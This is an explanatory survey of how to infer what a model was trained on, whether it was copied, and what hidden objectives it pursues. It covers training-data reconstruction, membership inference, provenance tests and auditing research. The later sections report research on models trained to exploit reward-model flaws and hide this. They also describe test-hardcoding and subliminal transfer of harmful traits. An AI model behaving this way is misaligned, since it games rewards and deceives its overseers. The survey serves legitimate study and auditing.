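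Refael and colleagues tested whether a search would find false solutions. They trained a network on 500 artificial data points that all lay at distance 1 from the origin, then started searches at different distances from the origin. Searches that started further from distance 1 gave worse reconstructions, but all of them satisfied the equations about equally well, so an attacker couldn't have used the equations to tell the good reconstructions from the bad ones.

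In another test, they added a constant to every pixel of small photographs before training. With a shift of 0.5, half the normal range of brightness, the search recovered only vague features of a few images. With a shift of 5, it failed entirely. Many of the results looked like averages of several training images, as expected from the merging argument.

Refael and colleagues suggest a secret shift as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might be able to infer it from the model. This seems a real danger for networks with normalization layers, since the means those layers store could reveal the average brightness of the shifted images.

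Reconstruction also depends on the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into updates. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) compared the simple rule above, SGD, with two popular alternatives, Adam and Muon. They adapted the attack to each optimizer and scored how closely the best 30 reconstructions resembled real training images. They considered reconstructions that scored above 0.4 visually recognizable.

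| Training images | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Small photographs, two classes | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Adam does badly because, in theory, its limiting conditions depend only on which weights are largest and whether they are positive or negative. Ten photographs on the margin would give at most ten useful equations for more than 30,000 unknowns. Muon's lead over SGD is less certain because SGD approaches its limiting state very slowly. Training SGD to a very low error on only 100 photographs raised its score to 0.62, compared with 0.70 for Muon.

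The attacks in the table used no explicit assumptions about what images look like, although the test with 100 photographs penalized impossible brightness values. Their success doesn't contradict the proof of ambiguity, because a search can find the right answer even when wrong ones also fit. The scores overstate how useful the attack would be in practice, because the researchers chose the best 30 reconstructions by comparing 1,000 candidates with the real training images, which an attacker wouldn't have. An attacker would also need to know the optimizer, and could recover only images near the margin.

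The two papers share two authors but emphasize opposite effects of long training. As the weights approach the limiting state, the real images fit the equations better, which should help an attacker, but a wider range of false images can fit them too. Which effect matters more probably depends on how much the attacker already knows.

### Estimating what a model was fine-tuned on

A less ambitious goal is to estimate how much of the training data came from each of several sources. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The method needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and some labelled examples from each possible source.

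The path the weights took from the base model to the fine-tuned one is usually unknown, so the method uses a straight line and creates 15 artificial checkpoints along it. At the halfway checkpoint, for example, every weight is the average of its starting and final values. The method then calculates how training on each labelled example would move the weights from each checkpoint, and how much of that movement is towards the fine-tuned model.

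Suppose a model has only two weights and the direction to the fine-tuned model is (3, 4), which has length 5. A sports article that would move the weights by (6, 8) scores (6 × 3 + 8 × 4)/5 = 10, and a business article that would move them by (4, −3) scores 0. If sports articles consistently score higher, they probably made up more of the fine-tuning data. A simple formula can convert the average scores into percentages, or a small neural network can learn the conversion from models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

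Huang and colleagues tested the method on two small, old language models, BERT and GPT-2. They used four text collections, such as news articles and reviews, and treated the categories within each collection as the sources. The table gives the average error in a category's share, so 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
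| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the simple formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The researchers used membership inference, which tests whether particular texts were in the training data, and added up its results for each category. This did better than WARP's simple formula on BERT. The GPT-2 results are modest. On the collection with ten categories, the best version of WARP had an error of about 0.064, compared with 0.069 for assuming that every category had an equal share.

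Surprisingly, the artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during fine-tuning. The real checkpoints gave errors of 0.074 for BERT and 0.121 for GPT-2. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because real training paths are noisy. The straight line comes entirely from the two endpoints, so it adds no information about the path, but it may make the information in the endpoints easier to use.

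The method requires knowing which base model the developer started from. It also assumes the list of possible sources is complete. The researchers haven't yet tried it on large modern models, which usually go through several stages of training.

### Reading a tokenizer's merge list

For some models, the *tokenizer* released alongside the weights gives a much more precise estimate of the data mixture. A tokenizer splits text into the tokens that a language model reads. Developers usually build one by starting with single bytes, finding the pair that most often appears side by side in a collection of text, and merging it into a new token. They then recount the pairs and repeat the process. The finished tokenizer lists these merges in order. Companies often publish the tokenizer even when the model is closed, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost.

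Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realized that the order limits what the text could have been. Suppose it was a mixture of English and program code, with the following frequencies per thousand pairs:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 5 |
| semicolon and line break | 0 | 20 |
| "i" and "n" | 18 | 6 |

Let e be the share of English. If "th" was the first merge, it must have been at least as common as the semicolon pair:

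30e + 5(1 − e) ≥ 20(1 − e), so e ≥ 0.33

If the semicolon pair came next, it must have been at least as common as "in":

20(1 − e) ≥ 18e + 6(1 − e), so e ≤ 0.44

Two merges narrow the share of English to between 33% and 44%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives many such inequalities. The researchers estimate the frequencies from sample texts, so the inequalities may not all hold exactly. They therefore look for the mixture that violates the inequalities least.

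In tests with ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points. The error rose to about 1.3 points for types of English text, because books and web pages share most of their vocabulary. It was about 1.7 points for the ten languages when the tokenizer was trained on web text but the sample texts came from Wikipedia. The estimates also got worse when some languages were missing from the researchers' list, though they remained much better than random guessing.

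When applied to commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that 99% of GPT-2's training text was English, which fits what OpenAI had said about it. It also estimated that code made up 63% of the training text for GPT-3.5, and that languages other than English made up 39% for GPT-4o.

These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For Meta's first Llama model, Hayase and colleagues estimated that 23% of the tokenizer's text came from books, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. The researchers suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture. Developers can also copy a tokenizer. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list came from GPT-3.5's and don't reflect Meta's data, so the researchers analysed only the 27,744 merges that Meta had added.

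### Inferring the training settings

Much less is known about recovering settings such as the optimizer or the step size. In the April 2026 lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson called it an open question whether anyone could infer these settings from a published language model, and described inferring the optimizer as "not yet researched". Some earlier work examined small image networks. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) describes about 16,000 of them, most trained with randomly chosen settings, that researchers created to study what can be learned about training from weights.

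Finlayson suggests a test for whether a model was trained with Muon. A layer's weights form a matrix, or table of numbers, and its *singular values* measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Muon makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so a model trained with it might have weights with unusually even singular values. The test might not work because the finished weights are the sum of random starting weights and many different updates, and adding matrices with nearly equal singular values can produce a matrix with very unequal ones.

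The theory used by Habani and colleagues suggests a possible trace of training with Adam. In its limiting state, many weights should share the same maximum absolute value. Language models rarely train long enough on the same data to approach that state, so the trace may be absent from the models people most want to investigate. A fair test of either idea would need models trained on the same data with different optimizers, just as Rosenblum and colleagues compiled the same programs with different compilers.

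## Testing whether a model was trained on given data or derived from another

A novelist who suspects that a company trained its language model on her book only needs to find out whether that one text was in the training set, not reconstruct the whole set. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied this problem, called *membership inference*, for models that outsiders can only query. They were concerned about privacy, and one of their datasets consisted of hospital discharges, where merely being in the data is sensitive. Copyright lawsuits have since made the problem more pressing, and AI developers face a similar one when they want to know whether a rival built its model from theirs.

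### Why a low loss is weak evidence

The simplest test measures the model's *loss* on a text, which is the log perplexity that some detectors of AI writing also measure. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the test classifies a text as part of the training set if its loss is below some threshold.

This test can fail because a good model assigns high probability to any plausible text, even text it wasn't trained on. Suppose a model has never seen a certain pancake recipe but gives each word a typical probability of 1/5, because recipes are so similar. The loss is log 5, or 1.61. A text full of unusual names, with a typical probability of 1/50, would have a loss of 3.91 before training. Training on it once might realistically lower that to 3.89, so the test would still identify the recipe as the training text.

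Researchers have tried to correct for this, for instance by looking only at a text's least likely words or by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size. Some of these methods seemed to work, but measuring their accuracy required texts that were certainly not in the training data, and researchers often chose texts written after the model was trained.

The WikiMIA collection treats Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members of a model's training data and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate the two groups without querying any model. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published attack identified 43.2% of the members. Checking whether an article mentioned a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3%, and a simple classifier based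 on word counts identified 94.7%.

The "blind" methods beat the best published attack on all eight collections examined. Even a one-month gap between papers left detectable differences. Physics and computer science papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4", which came out in March, or a tag from the template of a conference with a March deadline. The published attacks may still have picked up some real trace of training, but their accuracy on these collections is not evidence that they did.

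A fairer comparison is possible when a developer publishes the order of the training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used versions of the open Pythia models saved partway through training. Texts the model had already been trained on counted as members, and those due later in training counted as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differed only by chance. The blind classifiers did no better than guessing, as they should. Six published attacks, tested on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, did no better either. Their area under the curve ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, where 0.5 is guessing.

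Attacks that use more compute do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on different random halves of their data to learn how the loss on a given text changes when a model has seen it. Against models trained with the usual single pass through the data, the area under the curve ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. For one small model, two passes through half the data raised it from 0.62 to 0.74. These models had at most about a billion weights, and few people suing an AI company could afford to train thousands of larger ones.

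### The same model without the text

Better membership inference attacks may not be enough to convince a court that a model was trained on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that an accuser has to show a low false positive rate, and that the relevant rate is how often the test would flag this text if the company had trained the same model without it. Nobody outside the company can retrain the model to measure that rate. Testing the model on other texts doesn't measure it either, because those texts may be easier or harder to predict.

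Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, fan fiction and Wikipedia pages about them. A test that compared the published book with a version using the other name would wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the book.

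In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built the missing comparison for one small open model, OLMo 2 1B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the data order for a late training stage of 50 billion tokens. Banaei and colleagues re-ran this stage with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in some new documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, flipping a coin to decide which document in each pair to include. The institute's own model, which had been trained on none of the candidate documents, served as the control.

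The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. The inserted document's tokens became about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner's. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace. But the gains varied so much between documents that they were weak evidence about any single one. Even with the twin model for comparison, which no real accuser would have, the standard test caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. That is a likelihood ratio of 3.8, well below the 8 that Royall requires. If one document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of flags would be wrong. Without any comparison model, no method caught more than 1.6% of members.

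With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition made papers easier to detect, and the test caught 79% of those inserted eight times, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

Because evidence accumulates across documents, thirteen matched pairs would usually be enough to show, at the 5% significance level, that a model had trained on a collection. A newspaper with thousands of articles could therefore show this much more easily than a novelist with one book, provided it had matching articles that were certainly not in the training data. The number of pairs needed also depends on the comparison model. A version trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as the twin, but the test would need 87 pairs with the checkpoint from before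 the final stage.

The experiment also supported the Harry Potter objection. Scientific papers left out of the training data became about 4% more probable under the model because it had trained on similar papers. This effect was nearly twice that of including a particular paper, so an accuser without closely matched non-members could easily mistake one effect for the other.

Zhang and colleagues accept a few kinds of proof that a model was trained on a given text. One is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, which would hardly happen by chance. Another is to plant a *canary*, a random string added only for this test, in the text before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in an article, then checks whether it is among the 1% of such numbers that the model finds most probable. Because the newspaper chose the number at random,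 a model that wasn't trained on the article has only a 1% chance of ranking it that high. The test therefore has a known false positive rate of 1%, and nobody has to retrain a model to calculate it.

### The order of the training data

Developers usually make a random choice of this kind anyway when they shuffle their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shuffle to test whether one model derives from another. The paper calls the original developer Alice and the suspected copier Bob.

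The method relies on models retaining recent training data better than older data. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, compares this to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new. A model's loss on a text drops sharply soon after it trains on that text, then rises slowly as training continues. The developers of Pythia had reported that memorized passages were spread evenly through training, which seemed to rule out such a test. Potts, a co-author of Kuditipudi's, thinks they missed the effect because they counted only passages the model could recite exactly.

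Alice takes a random sample of her training texts and notes when each one came up in training. She then measures the probability that Bob's model gives to each text. Some texts are simply easier to predict, so she can subtract the log-probability from an unrelated reference model:

sᵢ = log P_Bob(xᵢ) − log P_ref(xᵢ)

Finally, she calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the texts' positions in her training order. If Bob started from Alice's model, texts from late in her training should tend to score higher.

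The *null hypothesis*, which the test is designed to reject, is that Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run. If so, every order of the texts was equally likely to be hers, whatever scores his model gives them. With four texts there are 24 possible orders, so the chance that the scores rise in exactly Alice's order is 1 in 24. In general, the *p-value* is the share of possible orders that would give a correlation at least as high as the real one. The p-value is valid whatever data Bob used. Even if he trained on exactly the same texts as Alice, there would be no systematic correlation if he shuffled them himself.

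The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so Alice needs many texts. A correlation of 0.02 across 1,000 texts would have a p-value of about 0.26, which is very weak evidence. Across 100,000 texts, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 1 in 8 billion.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. In the three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's general ability to predict text. According to the appendix, they used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for each Pythia derivative and at least a million for each OLMo derivative, although the main text gives lower totals. The test can also work when Bob's service returns only text, because Alice can estimate the probabilities from its answers.

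The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. One widely used Pythia model is supposed to have been trained on a deduplicated version of the data, but its probabilities correlated with the order of the original version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and not with the order of the deduplicated one.

A low p-value shows that Bob's model depends on Alice's shuffle, but not that it descends from a particular model. The Pythia developers used the same data order for models of different sizes, so this test couldn't identify which model Bob had copied. An outsider would also have to trust Alice's record of the order. If she wrote it after seeing Bob's model, she could sort her texts by the probabilities his model gives them and produce a perfect correlation. She could prevent this suspicion by publishing a cryptographic hash of the order, a short code that commits her to it, before Bob released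 anything.

### When there is only text

If Alice suspects that a social media account is posting text from her model, she has the text but can't query the model that produced it. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two tests for this. In the first, Alice counts how many eight-token phrases in the account's text also occur in each batch of her training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. The table gives the median p-values for text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights.

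| Tokens of text | Model unchanged | After 10% more training |
|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.044 |

Nobody's posting history is likely to be that long, but the test might help estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from one model.

The second test needs far less text but much more computing. Alice goes back to a late checkpoint and repeats the last part of her training several times, shuffling the data differently each time. If Bob used her model, his text should be more probable under her original model than under these copies. The p-values are approximate, because exact ones would require retraining very many copies. With very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With OLMo 2 7B and only two reshuffled copies, 640 tokens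 gave a median p-value of 0.0014. The middle half of those p-values ranged from 0.000001 to 0.06, so a single short text could easily be inconclusive.

### Comparing two sets of weights

When both models' weights are public, an examiner can compare them directly. Zhu and colleagues published *independence tests* for this in 2025. These tests also get an exact null hypothesis from a random choice, in this case the random weights that training starts from. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping unit 7 with unit 300, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, and a random start makes either arrangement equally likely. If two models started independently, unit 7 in one should resemble the other's unit 7 no more than the other's unit 300. Fine-tuning keeps the units in their places. An examiner can therefore shuffle one model's units many times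 and count how often a shuffled copy is as similar to the other model as the version in its original order. Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair.

A thief who knows about the test can shuffle the units before releasing the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore also devised a test that first matches units between the two models. It resists shuffling and can find individual copied layers, but its p-values are no longer exact.

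*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring something that shuffling the hidden units can't change. In most language models, each block adds a correction to its input. If we ignore the nonlinear step between them, the correction comes from applying one weight matrix, W_in, and then another, W_out. Shuffling the hidden units reorders the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so the product M = W_out W_in stays the same.

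These products are somewhat alike in all trained models, because training tends to build up similar values along the diagonal. Thakur and Khoury remove this shared part by subtracting the average diagonal value from each diagonal entry:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), the average diagonal value is −2, and R has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The score for two models is the average similarity of R across their matching blocks. It is 1 for identical models and about 0 for unrelated ones.

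Compared with Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, two fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99. Code Llama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of a similar design all scored 0.0004 or less. The formal evidence is weaker than this large gap suggests. The test classifies two models as related if their score is higher than every score in a reference set of n unrelated models, which guarantees a p-value of only 1/(n + 1). With seven unrelated models, that is 1/8, however large the gap. A smaller p-value would require either more unrelated models or an assumption about how their scores are distributed.

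The method works only on models with the same number of blocks and the same width, and it can't tell which of two related models came first. Someone who stole a model could also train it further to lower the score. In one experiment on small networks, lowering the score to the threshold reduced the model's performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

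### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, just after Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. HonestAGI calculated how widely the weights in the attention matrices were spread in each layer of both models. The two series of layer values had a correlation of 0.927, which the group took as evidence of copying.

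Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had made Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

Profiles of this kind can be highly correlated even when the models are unrelated, so a correlation of 0.927 isn't conclusive. If the spread of the weights rises with depth in both models, for instance, their profiles will match well. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 21, 29, 40, which both rise, have a correlation of 0.998. Neighbouring layers also tend to be alike, so they aren't independent measurements. The method has no step like Alice's shuffle to make every possible profile equally likely for an unrelated model.

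Judging the figure requires comparing it with scores for unrelated models, preferably many of them with similar designs and training methods. HonestAGI had compared too few to show how rare 0.927 would be. People who identified themselves as Pangu developers replied on GitHub that the same method gave correlations above 0.8 for pairs involving Baichuan, another company's model. They had an obvious interest in the result, and 0.927 is still higher, but their figures make the fingerprint look much less distinctive.

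HonestAGI had not established a proper null, so its fingerprint neither proves the accusation nor clears Huawei. Alibaba is in the best position to settle the matter. If it shuffled Qwen's training data and recorded the order, it could run Kuditipudi and colleagues' test on Pangu's published weights without disclosing the data.

### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also copy a model without using its weights, through *distillation*, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher. Tests on weights can't detect this if the student started from its own random weights. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models, even though distillation had made their predictions more alike. Similar behaviour also isn't good evidence of copied weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained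 independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

The student's writing may still show which teacher it learned from. Wadhwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that shared phrases were an unreliable way to identify the teacher from several candidates. Sequences of parts of speech, such as "adjective, noun, and, adjective, noun", worked better, though the true teacher was always among the candidates. A model calling itself ChatGPT is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems, because a model can learn the phrase from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

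The owner of a teacher model can watermark its outputs to make students trained on them easier to detect. A student trained on watermarked text tends to favour the same "green" words that the watermark favours, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this preference was detectable when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

When a model's weights don't reveal how it was produced, the best evidence is often in documents. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI agent to search papers, code and data descriptions for other models that had helped build four open releases. The agent found 1,060 such dependencies, including some the developers hadn't known about, in chains up to eight steps long. Many involved models that had only filtered or rewritten training data, which leaves little or no trace in the weights. The search can find only documented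 dependencies, so the true number is probably higher.

### Traits hidden in numbers

A student can also pick up traits that the teacher's outputs don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the right format and fine-tuned a student on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

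They also used a teacher that earlier training had made prone to harmful answers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers did not find the trait when they inspected the data, and neither did language models asked to classify it.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls that any reader could learn. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain it. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change in its weights, Δ, and J describes how a model's output on some prompt responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. Training the student to imitate it with a small step of size η changes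 the student's weights by

η Jᵀ J Δ

The dot product of the student's weight change and the teacher's is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on any prompt never moves the student away from the teacher. For example, if Δ is (3, 4) and the output depends only on the first weight, the student moves by (3η, 0), which is partly in the teacher's direction. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply.

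An examiner who reads such a dataset and finds nothing wrong therefore can't conclude that it is harmless. A better check would be to fine-tune a copy of the student's base model on the data and see how its behaviour changes, but the examiner would need to know the base model and which traits to look for.

### Proof from training records

A developer who wants to show what went into a model can provide records of its training instead of leaving outsiders to infer it from the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a *proof of training data*, in which the developer gives a trusted inspector the data, the code and a series of checkpoints saved during training. The inspector has to test these records because they could be false.

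Repeating the whole training run would take too much compute, so an inspector can repeat a few short stretches and check the rest using the palimpsest effect, which means that each checkpoint should fit the data used just before it unusually well. Fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones lacked this pattern. The test could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used. Checking a 1% sample of the data adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training.

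The inspector must also rule out a false history that leads to the same weights. A developer could easily invent one by claiming that training started from the finished weights and took no steps. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines both the starting weights and the data order, so changing a single character of the data changes both completely. A dishonest developer therefore can't choose convenient starting weights or arrange the data to lead to a chosen result.

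Data the developer leaves out of the records is harder to catch, because the inspector can't test the model on unlisted texts. Adding 50% more data to one stretch of training, or 5% more of a different kind, made the weights move suspiciously far between checkpoints. Smaller additions can go unnoticed, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a task, because that data doesn't exist when training begins and so can't determine the seed.

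## Finding out what a language model was trained to pursue

Even a complete record of a model's training data wouldn't show what the model had learned to pursue. Companies train assistants partly by rewarding answers that score well, and a model could learn from this to be helpful or just to get high scores. Either way, it would give good answers on most tests.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

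Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle such a question. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into behaviour. The planner may be biased or irrational, as people are. An observer who knows the behaviour, π, perfectly still has to find a pair that satisfies

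p(R) = π

Any R at all can be part of such a pair, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π. Suppose an assistant puts chocolate in every recipe. Two explanations are:

- Its goal is to include chocolate, and it picks the action that serves its goal best.
- Its goal is to avoid chocolate, and it picks the action that serves its goal worst.

Both predict chocolate in every recipe, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many recipes the observer reads.

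Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so the two explanations above are about equally simple. An agent with no goal and a fixed habit of doing π is close to the simplest possible explanation, because every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer, since it has to specify all the agent's biases. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest.

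People still attribute goals to each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. Someone auditing a language model can make similar assumptions. Training with rewards should produce models that seek highly rewarded actions rather than avoid them, so the second explanation for the chocolate is very unlikely. But this is knowledge about the training process, which the auditor didn't get from the model's behaviour.

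An auditor may also have the model's weights, which the proof doesn't cover. Two networks that always give the same answers can compute them in different ways, so the weights may contain evidence about the model's goals that is missing from its behaviour.

### A game with a known answer

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tests whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective they had chosen, then asked four teams of researchers to work out what was wrong with it.

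The objective involved *reward models*, programs that imitate human judges by scoring a language model's answers during training. A reward model can make systematic errors, and a language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such errors. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that described all 52 flaws, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They used the other five to test what it had learned, since only a model that aimed for high scores, rather than one with 47 separate habits, would have reason to exploit them. Claude did exploit flaws it had not been trained to exploit, and the aim of high scores was the only thing that connected these odd behaviours.

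This is good evidence against separate habits, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies. A model might exploit the same flaws without aiming for a high score, just by behaving as it expected a trained assistant to behave.

At first the model readily explained its behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained it never to do this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

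The four teams didn't know any of this. Three had access to a sample of the training data, and the teams' access to the model also varied. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours. It then had to explain the cause and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded. Each had found the small set of documents about the flaws, and could then read the list or prompt the model for it, so none of the three successes was an inference from the model alone. The team without the data failed, but this is weaker evidence because it was only one team.

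The model's answers did contain some clues. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases. When auditors began its answer with the opening of a supposedly private note about what not to mention, it sometimes went on to mention reward models. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and says that a real model's problems may not be traceable to a small set of documents.

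### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

The fastest team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into recognizable parts. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a large collection of patterns, called features, and describes the activations using as few of them as it can:

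h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a feature and each a is that feature's strength. For example, the activations (2, 2) could be written as 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) or as 2 × (1, 1). The autoencoder tends to use 2 × (1, 1) because it needs only one feature. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most.

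The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One of them was most active on training documents about reward models' flaws. This seemed to show that the tool could extract hidden information from the model, but Anthropic later found that it worked equally well to do an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence.

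A different test gives better evidence that the tool can do more than search. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the training data for similar text to find out why, the search returns only other recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about flaws in reward models, as well as some about cooking. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is evidence about why the model added it, which the recipe alone could not provide, although naming the features still required the training texts.

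AI agents have played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that the win rate rose to 42% when software combined the findings of many agents working in parallel. The most important tools were interpretability and searches of the training data, so these wins weren't inferences from the model alone either. The researchers had also developed the agent on this game, which may have inflated its results.

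Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated the model using Meta's Llama 3.3. They found one feature that became active when the model exploited several unrelated flaws, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. They found it with a standard autoencoder that hadn't been trained on the documents about the flaws. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and they didn't test whether an auditor would have recognized its importance.

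### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Auditing one model can't show how often audits succeed in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3, four trained for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, like flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain situations.

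An AI agent questions each model and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counts as a success if another AI judges any of the ten to be right. In March 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% with plain conversation and above 50% with the best tools. The table gives some figures from the paper's current version.

| Tool added to plain conversation | Successful audits |
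|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Model writes user messages | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the reply | 51.6% |
| Results from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second AI to write many varied prompts. Without the second AI, the same techniques did no better than plain conversation, partly because the agent seldom used them well. Shifting the models' activations towards honesty made the agent's results worse, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then followed false leads.

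Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated at impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

These success rates overstate how well an auditor would do in a real investigation. An audit could count as successful with nine wrong guesses, and a real investigator would have nobody to pick out the right one. The benchmark also has no false positive rate, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. It therefore can't be used to judge how much weight to give an auditor's accusation when a model may have no hidden behaviour.

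### When the model writes the user's messages

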